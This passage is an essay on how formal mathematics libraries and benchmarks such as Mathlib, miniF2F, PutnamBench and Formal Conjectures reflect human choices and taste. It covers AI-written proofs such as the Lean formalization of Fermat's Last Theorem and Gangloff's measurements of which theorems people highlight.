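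Unrelated subjects leave far more freedom. Add basic group theory, which needs none of the four, and it can go in any of five places in either order. That makes 10 permitted orders, or 3.32 bits. Now take two unrelated subjects, each a chain of 100 theorems in which every theorem depends on the one before. The only choice is how to interleave the chains, but there are

$$\binom{200}{100} \approx 9\times 10^{58}$$

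ways to do it, or about 196 bits.

As with the rules of Go, this number is only an upper limit on what the order could reveal about the makers. Much of the order of work on Mathlib probably depended on which volunteers turned up and what they felt like doing. A learner that saw only the finished library would also miss most of that order. It could see which other files each Lean file uses and the sequence of theorems within a file, but the order in which people wrote the files is in the project's version history, along with their names and the dates.

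The measure also depends on the definitions. If the integral of f is defined as a function whose derivative is f, derivatives have to come before integrals, and the one free bit disappears.

### Four orders for integration

Integration shows how far apart the various orders can be.

| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Areas of curved figures (Archimedes, 3rd century BC); fundamental theorem (17th century); exact definition of limits (19th century); Lebesgue's integral (1902); filters (1937) |
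| Teaching, in the French syllabus | Limits; derivatives; integrals over an interval; improper integrals; Lebesgue's integral |
| Logical dependence | Limits before any integral; the school integral and Lebesgue's in either order, unless one is defined from the other |
| Formalization, in Mathlib | Filters; limits; Lebesgue's integral; integrals over an interval; fundamental theorem |

A library in Lean can't follow the order in which mathematics was discovered, because Lean won't accept a proof that uses an undefined idea. People can work with such an idea for a century or more. Newton and Leibniz, for example, had the fundamental theorem of calculus long before anybody could say exactly what a limit was.

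Mathlib puts the general theory first. Its contributors defined the integral from a to b as a special case of a generalization of Lebesgue's integral, which itself handles many functions that the school version cannot. They treated limits in the same way. x can approach a number from the left, from the right or from both sides, or go to plus or minus infinity, and f(x) can approach a number or go to plus or minus infinity. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 kinds of limit, each with its own definition in a careful textbook. Mathlib uses filters instead. A filter is a collection of sets that count as large, such as "all sets that contain every number beyond some point". With filters, one definition covers all 15 cases: f tends to L if, for every neighbourhood of L, the set of x that f sends into it is large.

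This saves much repetition, but it makes the library hard to read. A volunteer helping with the French checklist, who had just finished a Lean tutorial on analysis, could not find the definition of a convergent sequence in Mathlib. Massot replied that Mathlib contained everything in the tutorial except some material from its last file, but that someone who knows only the elementary theory can find it very hard to recognize.

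Generality has not taken care of everything. Improper integrals, which run to infinity, are on the list of missing topics, and Lebesgue's theory does not simply replace them. The integral

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2}$$

exists as the limit of integrals from 0 to larger and larger numbers, but not as a Lebesgue integral, because the areas above and below the axis are both infinite.

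Arguably, any makers who want to reuse their work must put the general theory first, or else prove the same thing many times. But they would need to have already discovered the general theory, which people found through special cases. A learner that mistook the order of the library for the order of discovery would wrongly conclude that its makers thought of filters before they measured the area of a circle.

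### When AI systems began to write the proofs

In 2026, the people who chose which theorems to formalize often no longer wrote the formal text themselves. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only one line of it, the statement of the theorem. Claude's agents wrote the statements of all the intermediate theorems, checked one another's statements and proved them, along with about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the theorem to see whether Claude could make progress on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* quotes two of his few instructions, including "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

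Others had chosen to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem before him. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed it about ten years after Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Buzzard began a multi-year project in 2024. It was the last theorem on Wiedijk's page without a formal proof. In *FLT*, a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing a "20-year-old benchmark".

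The agents followed an exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, so their choice of intermediate theorems is not an independent sample of what a non-human mathematician finds useful. They could have taken a different route, since Buzzard's team had been working from a more modern proof, but people had already built both. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do.

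The agents did decide for themselves how much to prove and when. Their order differed from the historical one. On the first day they proved the existence of Taylor–Wiles primes, an ingredient from the 1990s, and on the fifth a theorem that Barry Mazur published in 1977. They proved several of the deepest results only in the special cases that the argument needed, whereas Mathlib's contributors usually prove results in general form. Anthropic says that the proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. Excluding generated boilerplate, about 7% of the proof's lines come from failed earlier attempts. Even without names or comments, a learner might guess that the makers of this library had one goal and did not tidy up afterwards.

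In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says he spent most of 2025 on a theorem about automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetrical functions. Mathematicians had known the theorem since the 1960s and his project could have assumed it, but he wanted some of the objects in its proof to be in Mathlib. Someone who only wanted to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem would have had no reason to do this.

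The other large formal proofs of 2026 also had targets that people had made famous. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious* describes how an AI company's agent formalized Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions early in the year. That work had won a Fields Medal in 2022. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine notes that this question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has also been filling gaps on Wiedijk's page, in a list that two people drew up for a conference in 1999. It now has the credit for HOL Light's proof that the standard axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, and it shares the credit for Green's theorem with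 John Harrison, who wrote most of HOL Light's other entries.

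## How competition and research problems became benchmarks

Wiedijk's 100 theorems are enough to compare proof assistants, but developers of AI systems wanted hundreds of problems at graded levels of difficulty. School competitions already had a large stock. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, turned some of it into a benchmark. The name is short for "formal-to-formal": a system receives each problem in a language such as Lean and has to return a proof in the same language. The 488 statements come from these sources:

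| Source | Statements |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 40 |
| AMC and AIME, two American school contests | 120 |
| MATH, a collection of exercises graded by difficulty | 260 |
| Other school and undergraduate material | 68 |

An Olympiad problem has to meet several conditions set by the contest rather than by mathematics. Students get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. They come from more than a hundred countries, so a problem can require only what schools almost everywhere teach, and by convention no calculus. It has to be new, fit in a few lines and have a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a morning. Countries propose problems, a committee makes a shortlist divided into algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and the team leaders vote on the final six. The problem that Venkatesh and AlphaProof both solved was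 the fourth number theory problem (N4) on the 2024 shortlist.

Geometry here means the study of triangles and circles in the plane. It usually accounts for one or two of the six problems, although it is a very small part of current research. It suits a contest because students can prove surprising things about a triangle with little preparation.

miniF2F includes very little of that geometry because Zheng and colleagues chose exercises that most proof assistants could express, and the formal libraries then had little geometry or combinatorics. The set is mainly algebra, number theory and inequalities. Google DeepMind also treated geometry separately at the 2024 Olympiad, using AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, for the others. Together they reached silver-medal standard, but neither solved the two combinatorics problems. The AlphaProof team also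 introduced formal-imo, a set of Olympiad problems in Lean.

Formalizing a contest problem often changes it. For multiple-choice questions in miniF2F, Zheng and colleagues stated the correct option as a theorem. If contestants had to find all numbers with some property, the formal version supplies the answer and requires only a proof, which is sometimes much easier. Word problems became equations, which removed any details such as coins or trains. Zheng and colleagues dropped problems in which this translation was most of the difficulty. A learner that studied miniF2F would see much less of the makers' surroundings than a child who took the original exams.

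Some of the changes were mistakes. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and ordinary-language versions disagreed in more than half of the problems. When they tested systems that had to translate each problem into Lean before proving it, the best accuracy was 40% on the original set and 70% on a corrected one.

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, formalized 640 Putnam competition problems by hand, all in both Lean and Isabelle. The competition has two sessions of six problems, and *Ax-Prover* (2025) notes that the problems in each session are generally accepted to get harder from the first to the sixth. They cover undergraduate subjects, including abstract algebra, analysis, linear algebra and probability.

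AI systems have now solved nearly all of miniF2F and PutnamBench. In 2021 the best system Zheng and colleagues tried proved 29.2% of the test half of miniF2F, given eight attempts at each problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind, reports that systems now routinely exceed 99%. The first provers tested on PutnamBench solved only a handful of problems, whereas Moalla and colleagues' system solved all but two of 672. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam exam, which was new at the time.

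### The last three digits of a power of 1978

A formal statement can retain much of the contest it came from. In Problem 1 of the 1978 Olympiad, for example, contestants had to find whole numbers m and n, with 1 ≤ m < n, such that 1978ᵐ and 1978ⁿ end in the same three digits and m + n is as small as possible.

The two powers end in the same three digits when 1000 divides their difference, which is

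$$1978^n - 1978^m = 1978^m\,(1978^{\,n-m} - 1).$$

Since 1000 is 8 × 125, both 8 and 125 must divide this product.

- The bracket is odd, so 8 has to divide 1978ᵐ. Because 1978 is 2 × 989, this means that m is at least 3.
- 5 does not divide 1978, so 125 has to divide the bracket. Modulo 5, the powers of 1978 return to 1 at every fourth step, so n − m is a multiple of 4. Modulo 125, 1978⁴ leaves remainder 6, and the first power of 6 that leaves remainder 1 is the 25th. So n − m is a multiple of 100.

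The answer is m = 3 and n = 103, with a sum of 106. Both powers end in 352. One way to write the result in Lean is

```
theorem last_digits : IsLeast {s : ℕ | ∃ m n : ℕ, 1 ≤ m ∧ m < n ∧
    1978 ^ m % 1000 = 1978 ^ n % 1000 ∧ s = m + n} 106
```

where `%` gives the remainder after division. Replacing `last_digits`, `IsLeast` and `ℕ` by arbitrary labels removes the words, but 1978 and 1000 have to stay, because without them it would be a different theorem. Writing them in binary would not help either, since 1000 would still be the cube of ten.

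Setters with eight fingers would probably have asked about the last three digits in base eight, which replaces 1000 with 512, or 2⁹. The problem then becomes almost trivial. From the ninth power on, every power of 1978 ends in three zeros in base eight, and no power before the ninth has the same ending as a later one, so the answer is 9 and 10. The original is interesting because ten has two different prime factors and 1978 is a multiple of only one.

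The year matters too. Here is what contestants would have found if the setters had used the same question in the next two years:

| Year in the problem | m | n | m + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 | 103 | 106 |
| 1979 | 1 | 51 | 52 |
| 1980 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In 1980 the question would have been far too easy, because the powers of a number that ends in 0 soon end in 000. The setters used a number that was notable only for being the date, and it happened to work well.

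Olympiad problem setters often used the year of the contest as a number in their problems. The last problem of 1981 asked for the value of a function at (4, 1981), and the first problem of 1982 asked for the value of another at 1982. The 1975 contest instead used 4444. Contestants had to add up the decimal digits of 4444⁴⁴⁴⁴, then repeat this twice, each time with the digits of the previous sum. A single 1978 looks like any other number, but a large collection of contest problems would probably contain unusually many numbers between 1959, when the Olympiad began, and the current year.

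miniF2F also puts the year in the names of contest problems, such as `imo_1997_p5` for problem 5 of the 1997 Olympiad. Anyone can delete the year from these names, but not the 1978 from the theorem above.

### The questions of Paul Erdős

As systems ran out of contest problems, developers turned to research, where nobody guarantees that a problem has a solution within hours or at all. *Formal Conjectures* had 7,559 statements in Lean by the autumn of 2026. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved ones, and the remaining 2,994 are mostly small tests of whether the definitions are right. They come from existing lists:

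| Source | Open problems | All statements |
|---|---|---|
| Problems of Paul Erdős | 827 | 3,424 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 879 |
| On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences | 190 | 1,800 |
| Journal papers and preprints | 133 | 600 |
| Ben Green's list | 98 | 284 |
| Written on the Wall II | 9 | 171 |
| Others | 99 | 401 |

Half of the open statements therefore go back to Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He travelled constantly, wrote about 1,500 papers and posed problems wherever he went, often offering a small cash prize for a solution. Some problems account for several statements because contributors also formalize special cases and variants.

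The collection is usable because the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website for Erdős's problems in 2023. Some of the problems were ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He hoped that modern methods would resolve the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems that marked the limits of knowledge. His site also gave AI developers a long list of problems that people had already checked and sorted into open and solved, although he had not designed it as a test for AI systems.

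The subjects of *Formal Conjectures* reflect this history. About 62% of its statements are labeled "number theory" and 31% "combinatorics", the two fields in which Erdős did most of his work. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance, has 23% in number theory, 7% in combinatorics, and 15% in geometry and topology. No branch of topology is among the ten most common labels in *Formal Conjectures*. The categories do not match exactly, but that does not explain such large differences. Plane geometry also has a smaller share than it had in the school contests. Only 141 statements, under 2%, have the plain label "geometry", which covers more than triangles and circles.

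Erdős's taste is part of the reason, and Mathlib's coverage is another. His problems are mostly about whole numbers, finite sets and graphs (networks of points and lines), and Mathlib has had good definitions of all these for years. A problem about a more elaborate object can't be formalized until somebody defines that object in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges two biases, one towards famous conjectures and Erdős problems and one towards what Mathlib covers. It also influences Mathlib, since contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have written 251 files of missing definitions and lemmas and are gradually moving the results into Mathlib. In a few years, Mathlib's definitions might show Erdős's influence too.

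Even carefully worded research problems rely on unwritten conventions that mathematicians share. In one of his problems, Ben Green takes two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite, that is, a product of smaller numbers. Taken literally, the answer is no, because if N is 1 and both sets contain only 1, the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green obviously meant large N, and any mathematician would read it that way, but in Lean someone has to write that condition down. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that failed to express what the author intended, and 23 of them had left out a convention of this kind. So problems in ordinary language contain some evidence of what their authors took for granted, and formalizing them correctly removes part of it.

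AI systems have made some progress on the set. Google DeepMind chose a fixed sample of 100 open statements, and people or machines have since settled 13 of them with a formal proof. One more followed from another new result, and three turned out to have been solved already. On a separate sample of 100 statements that were not open, the best system proved 68. The resolved share of the wider database of Erdős problems has changed faster, rising from 35.5% to 47.2% according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that tracks the database.

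### Lists made by a community

Topologists have their own problem list, and its history shows that a problem can leave a list unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), Rob Kirby published 80 open problems in 1978 and a second version in 1997. When a few dozen mathematicians met in 2023 to write a third, most of the old problems were still open, but many had gone out of style. The organisers wanted hard problems whose solution might change the field. Maggie Miller, one of the 14 editors, said that people consider some subfields prestigious, while with others "nobody cares about it".

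Such lists also influence which theorems get proved. Kirby himself started from a list of seven problems that John Milnor presented at a conference in 1963. In 1969 he proved most of the remaining cases of one of them, the annulus conjecture, which says that the region between two suitably nested spheres always has the expected shape. His university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary. Rewards like these can draw people to a question, so the fact that many worked on it is weak evidence that they would all have reached it through the mathematics alone.

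The lists share some problems, but the people who write them read one another's lists, and *Formal Conjectures* copies several outright. The overlap therefore may not mean that certain questions are hard to avoid.

### Fame as a target

Famous problems attract AI companies because outsiders can see that solving one is an achievement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* uses a criterion about people when it describes all ten as being of substantial interest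 to the mathematicians in their fields.

Two months later OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and on October 6 released papers on 372 of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. In 78 cases the result was a counterexample.

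Each of the 372 problems was selected twice, first by mathematicians who cared enough to write it down and then by the model's ability to make progress on it. The list of problems the model failed to solve would help separate the two effects, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released it. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether a field is missing from the results because the model did badly there or because OpenAI gave it few problems from that field.

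djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December, including the Riemann hypothesis. A total like that means little without some measure of how much each problem matters. One possible measure is how often papers mention it. Counting mentions avoids asking anyone's opinion of a problem, but it rewards problems that are old, that belong to large fields, or that many papers take as an assumption. Mathematicians also mention a problem more often because others have done so. A ranking by mentions would be a good record of where human attention went, and for that reason it couldn't show where mathematics alone would have directed it.

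Other benchmarks depend less on fame. For First Proof, mathematicians including Martin Hairer and Mohammed Abouzaid each contributed a question from their own unfinished research. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that the questions were unpublished, which keeps the answers out of training data. Each question also reflects what one person happened to be working on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that mathematicians propose and an editorial board reviews for notability. Epoch AI keeps a problem only if a computer can check the solution without anyone reading a proof. This favours questions whose answer is a number or an explicit construction, much as Zheng and colleagues' choice of proof assistants favoured algebra.

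Many mathematicians object to this use of their problems. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that treating open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that solving listed problems earns mathematicians credit but is only a proxy for what matters, new understanding. If he is right, a library full of solved benchmark problems would misrepresent even what its makers valued.

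### Problems that machines proposed

Machines have so far had little effect on which problems become benchmarks. Only one of the named sources in *Formal Conjectures*, Written on the Wall II, is the work of a program. It lists conjectures from Graffiti.pc, which Ermelinda DeLaViña developed. The program calculates properties of many graphs, such as the average distance between two points, and looks for inequalities between those properties that always seem to hold. A person still decided which properties it should compare. The list accounts for 171 of the 7,559 statements, or 2.3%, and for only 9 of the 1,642 open problems. Self-play systems such as STP generate millions of problems, but they use them for practice rather than as benchmarks.

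ProofAtlas uses language models to rank problems, but its ranking is closer to a summary of mathematicians' opinions than to an independent judgment. People posed the problems, the criteria include "scholarly and historical fame", and the models learned from human writing. Models from four families compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model combines these comparisons into a single order. Leech and colleagues used an edition of the ranking to report that OpenAI's results covered 90 of the top 500 problems.

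AI systems have had more influence on how people word a problem. Most recent contributors to *Formal Conjectures* use AI tools to write the Lean statements, and AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove everything in the collection. When it succeeds, it is usually because the statement was wrong. In problem 978, Erdős asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed extra conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same such power, for which the answer is trivially no. Bloom has reworded a number of problems on his website after such corrections.

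The success of AI systems may also change which problems people publish. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers to keep bots from collecting them. If this becomes common, future lists of open problems will be a worse guide to what mathematicians want to know, because some of the questions they care about most will be missing.

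## Measurements of shared judgement and individual taste

Lists and prizes record what people think of a few hundred famous theorems and problems. Mathlib has hundreds of thousands of theorems, most of which are there only to help prove something else. Commelin (2021), in *AI and artistic taste*, put the share of dull helper lemmas at 95% and wondered whether an AI could learn to tell them from the main results. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried something similar, collecting theorems that mathematicians had already singled out, rather than asking them for their opinions, and looking for measurable properties that those theorems share.

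### Three ways to highlight a theorem

Gangloff took 237,115 theorems from a recent version of Mathlib, leaving out most of those that Lean generates automatically. People highlight some of them in three ways:

- Contributors list the main results at the top of a file. They have done this for 3,205 theorems.
- Curators link 414 theorems from four lists: Wiedijk's 100 theorems, a longer list drawn from Wikipedia, an overview of the library, and the undergraduate checklist that follows the French syllabus.
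- A comment gives the theorem a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these, 1,098 of them named after a person.

The three groups overlap very little. Any two of them share at most 10% of their combined theorems.

For every theorem, Gangloff then computed 15 numbers that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, and the height of the theorem, which is the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. Others measure how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on, how much the theorem resembles earlier ones, and how easily a language model can predict the statement with its name hidden. Each number is relative to other theorems in the same area, so a proof doesn't count as long just because proofs in that area usually are. A theorem's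 score is a weighted sum,

$$I(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + w_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_{15}\varphi_{15}(x),$$

where the φs are the 15 numbers. A standard statistical method chooses the weights so that highlighted theorems tend to get high scores, and Gangloff tested them on files that had played no part in choosing them.

The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted theorem scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary theorem from the same area of mathematics. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two highlighted theorems score 9 and 5, and three ordinary ones score 7, 4 and 2, the 9 is higher than all three ordinary scores and the 5 is higher than two of them. The highlighted theorem scores higher in 5 of the 6 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

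| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 numbers | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| The 15 numbers and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

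An AUROC of 0.783 is well above chance, but ordinary theorems are so common that a ranking with this score would not produce a good list of main results. In an area with 10 main results and 730 ordinary theorems, which is about Mathlib's proportion, a main result would on average rank below nearly 160 ordinary theorems.

The table also covers two older ideas. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which Aksenov and colleagues proposed, predicts moderately well which theorems people highlight, though no single number does as well as all 15 together. Later use in other proofs is a poor predictor, although Aksenov and colleagues and Wolfram expected interesting theorems to be well connected. Adding later use to the 15 numbers changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. So people don't mainly highlight the theorems that other proofs rely on.

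The weights give a higher score to a theorem that has a long proof relative to its statement, depends on a long chain of earlier results, draws on several areas and states its hypotheses in full. They give a lower score to one that closely resembles the results it uses. Part of this is true almost by definition, because people split long proofs into lemmas, and the theorem they were aiming at then depends on those lemmas. Anyone who divided up their proofs would produce much the same pattern, whatever they found interesting.

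### How much the three groups agree

Gangloff next fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of highlighting at once. On their own, these shared weights give AUROCs of 0.758, 0.829 and 0.822. To see how much they lose, subtract the 0.5 that guessing would give and compare with the separate weights. For main results,

$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} = \frac{0.258}{0.283} \approx 0.91,$$

so the shared weights keep 91% of the signal. They keep 99% of it for lists and 98% for names.

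These percentages are slightly inflated, because each kind of highlighting helped to determine the shared weights used to predict it. In a harder test, Gangloff fitted weights to one kind and applied them to another. By the same calculation, the share kept is between 73% and 95%, and it is lowest when weights learned from named theorems are used to find main results. The people who compile lists, for example, care most about height, while the contributors who mark main results put more weight on novelty.

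When Gangloff gave each area of Mathlib its own weights, the predictions got slightly worse, by 0.010 to 0.026. Each area has fewer examples to learn from, so its weights are less reliable, and any real difference in taste between areas was too small to make up for that. The same was true of about 30 subject categories of research papers. Different tastes might be expected, since the mathematician Timothy Gowers has contrasted the problem-solving culture of combinatorics with the theory-building culture of other fields.

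This doesn't show that algebraists and probabilists like the same things. An algebraist may prize a classification and a probabilist may prize a sharp estimate, but both could have short statements and long, deep proofs. The 15 numbers don't measure a theorem's content, so they can't be used to distinguish these preferences.

Individual mathematicians have small but consistent tastes of their own that persist from paper to paper. Gangloff took papers by 500 prolific mathematicians and counted the results stated in each introduction as highlighted. Gangloff then split each author's papers into two halves and tested whether the author departed from the common weights in the same way in both. The correlation between the halves was 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers in an author's main field. Knowing an author's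 taste raised the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

### The same weights in Metamath and HOL Light

All of Mathlib's contributors belong to one community, so Gangloff also tried the shared weights on two libraries with different logics and authors. Only five of the numbers are available for all three libraries: statement length, hypotheses, the ratio of proof to statement, height and the spread of areas. The last column below shows how well each library's own weights perform on the same five numbers.

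| Library and kind of theorem | Number | Mathlib's weights | Own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, 100 theorems list | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, cited from a textbook | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 theorems list | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
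| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Mathlib's weights work well for theorems named after people. They even beat the libraries' own weights there, probably because the libraries' weights come from few examples. Mathlib's weights also work for Metamath's part of the 100 theorems list, but less well for HOL Light's part.

The test shows that famous theorems tend to have long proofs and rest on a lot of earlier material in whichever system someone formalizes them, which is a fact about the theorems. Gangloff goes too far in taking it as evidence that the shared preference is more objective than agreement within one library could show, because the three communities did not independently decide that these theorems mattered. All three libraries use the same list of 100 theorems, which is also one of the four lists Gangloff used to fit Mathlib's weights. The theorem names also come from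 a common stock, such as Lagrange, Sylow and Cayley–Hamilton.

Mathlib's weights do worse than guessing on Metamath's theorems with other names, scoring 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, that people named because they use them constantly. Their proofs are short and sit near the bottom of the library. They resemble the laws of logic picked out by Wolfram's rule, which marks a theorem if it doesn't follow from simpler ones. A theorem can therefore stand out in at least two ways, as a starting point for other results or as the end of a long argument. Gangloff's weights capture only the second, and a single scale of interest can't cover both.

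### The canon and the language model

Gangloff used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model, to rate each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). When the model was given the proof as well as the statement, its ratings did roughly as well as the 15 numbers on main results and names. They did better on curated lists, scoring 0.820 against 0.775 on the same sample of about 24,000 theorems.

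Gangloff concludes that the model has learned the canon of taught and celebrated results. This is knowledge about a community, and nobody could compute it from a theorem and its proof. If the model's advantage came from memorizing famous statements, it should be largest on the lists of landmark theorems and disappear on the undergraduate syllabus, but it is about the same on all of them. The model should also do best on named theorems, and it doesn't.

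Gangloff reached this conclusion by elimination, but the model's answers might instead reflect some mathematical merit that the 15 numbers do not measure. The prompt does not help distinguish these explanations, because it required the model to predict how significant working mathematicians would consider the result.

The canon also helps predict what people will highlight next. Gangloff fitted the weights to Mathlib's lists as they stood on four earlier dates, then tested how well the scores predicted which theorems curators added later. The 15 numbers reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85, and the language model reached 0.85 to 0.89. Most of the additions, such as Roth's theorem, were famous long before anyone put them in Mathlib. To rule out the possibility that the judge was simply remembering this fame, Gangloff also tested it on 1,418 papers that appeared after the language models' release.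 The judge did slightly better on these than on older papers, though partly because the older files were incomplete.

### Which version, and which truths

In Gangloff's hardest test, the question is why people chose one version of a theorem over a close variant. For example, the theorem that there is a prime at least as large as any given n has a narrower version (a prime at least as large as n²), a weaker one (the same claim, only for n above 5) and a more general one (k different primes, all at least as large as n). A language model wrote variants like these for 1,467 highlighted theorems, and an automated prover confirmed that they were true. A typical group had six candidates.

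The weights ranked the human choice first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing and 34% for the language-model judge. The weights had initially reached 55%, when they included a measure of how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. Contributors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it reveals their choice.

Even the 33% seems to reflect how the language model writes variants. To check, Gangloff left one type of variant out of the training and removed the counts of arguments, which also show how a variant was made. The weights then ranked the human choice above a weaker or more general version only 55% or 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked it below narrower versions 84% of the time.

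Definitions were also hard to predict. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as the main ones. The numbers available in advance gave an AUROC of 0.609, later use gave 0.677, and the judge did worst, with 0.549. This method predicts concepts least well, and Venkatesh considers them the part of mathematics most adapted to human minds.

All of these tests compare theorems already in the library, or variants of them. Gangloff's weights can often distinguish a landmark from a helper lemma, but they were not tested against truths that nobody formalized. There is no reason to think the weights would separate Mathlib's contents from all other provable statements. They might well be higher for statements that no one wants, such as those about 0 = 1 that Pudlák studied, which are short but have very long proofs.

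### What people write and what Lean adds

Contributors to Mathlib also judge each result when they state it, because Lean lets them label it a "theorem" or a "lemma". The kernel treats the two alike, so the choice only records how important the result seemed. Li and colleagues compared these choices with the network of links they had extracted from Mathlib. As expected, other entries use theorems more often than lemmas, on average 5.16 times compared with 3.52, but there are many exceptions. Nothing in the library uses 48,177 of the theorems, while one lemma, about when two functions are equal, is used 15,574 times.

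They also looked for groups of entries that mostly link to one another, using a method that ignores names and folders. Seven large groups contain 99.1% of the network. One is mostly category theory, and others centre on algebra, combinatorics, number theory, and analysis with probability. So grouping entries by their links alone roughly reproduces the traditional subjects.

The details fit much less well, and 50.9% of all links run between different namespaces, the named families into which contributors sort their results. Category theory, a very general theory of structures and the maps between them, is the main exception, with 97.4% of its entries in one group. By contrast, no single namespace supplies more than about a sixth of the largest group.

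These groups may not be the natural divisions of mathematics, because Li and colleagues found them in the full network, in which Lean had inserted about three-quarters of the links. The most used entry, with 89,936 uses, is code that Lean adds when someone writes a numeral such as 2. Anyone who writes about real numbers automatically picks up links to the machinery for real numbers, which would group those entries together regardless of the theorems' content. A better test would keep only the links that people wrote. Different proofs of the same theorems could also change the network considerably, since 43.9% of the links come only from proofs and 8.1% only from statements.

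Some features of Lean's library, Mathlib, reflect a human habit of notation. Mathematicians write a group's operation sometimes as multiplication and sometimes as addition, and a textbook will prove a fact in one notation and say that the other case is similar. Lean needs both versions, so a program copies theorems from one notation to the other. Mathlib has 18,659 such pairs. In some families made up largely of copies, more than 80% of the theorems are used by nothing else in the library. The pairs would remain even if every name were replaced with an arbitrary label, and a careful reader could infer from them that the makers had two notations for the same idea.

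### Sloane's gap

Whole numbers offer a simpler test than theorems, because nobody has to decide how to state them. OEIS Wiki's *Frequency of appearance in the OEIS database* describes how Philippe Guglielmetti, a science blogger, searched in 2008 for the least interesting number, which he took to be the smallest one that appeared in no sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The encyclopedia stores only about the first 180 digits of each sequence, so some numbers are missing. The smallest missing number was then 8,795. Scientific American's *The Most Boring Number in the World Is* reports that it was 20,067 by March 2023.

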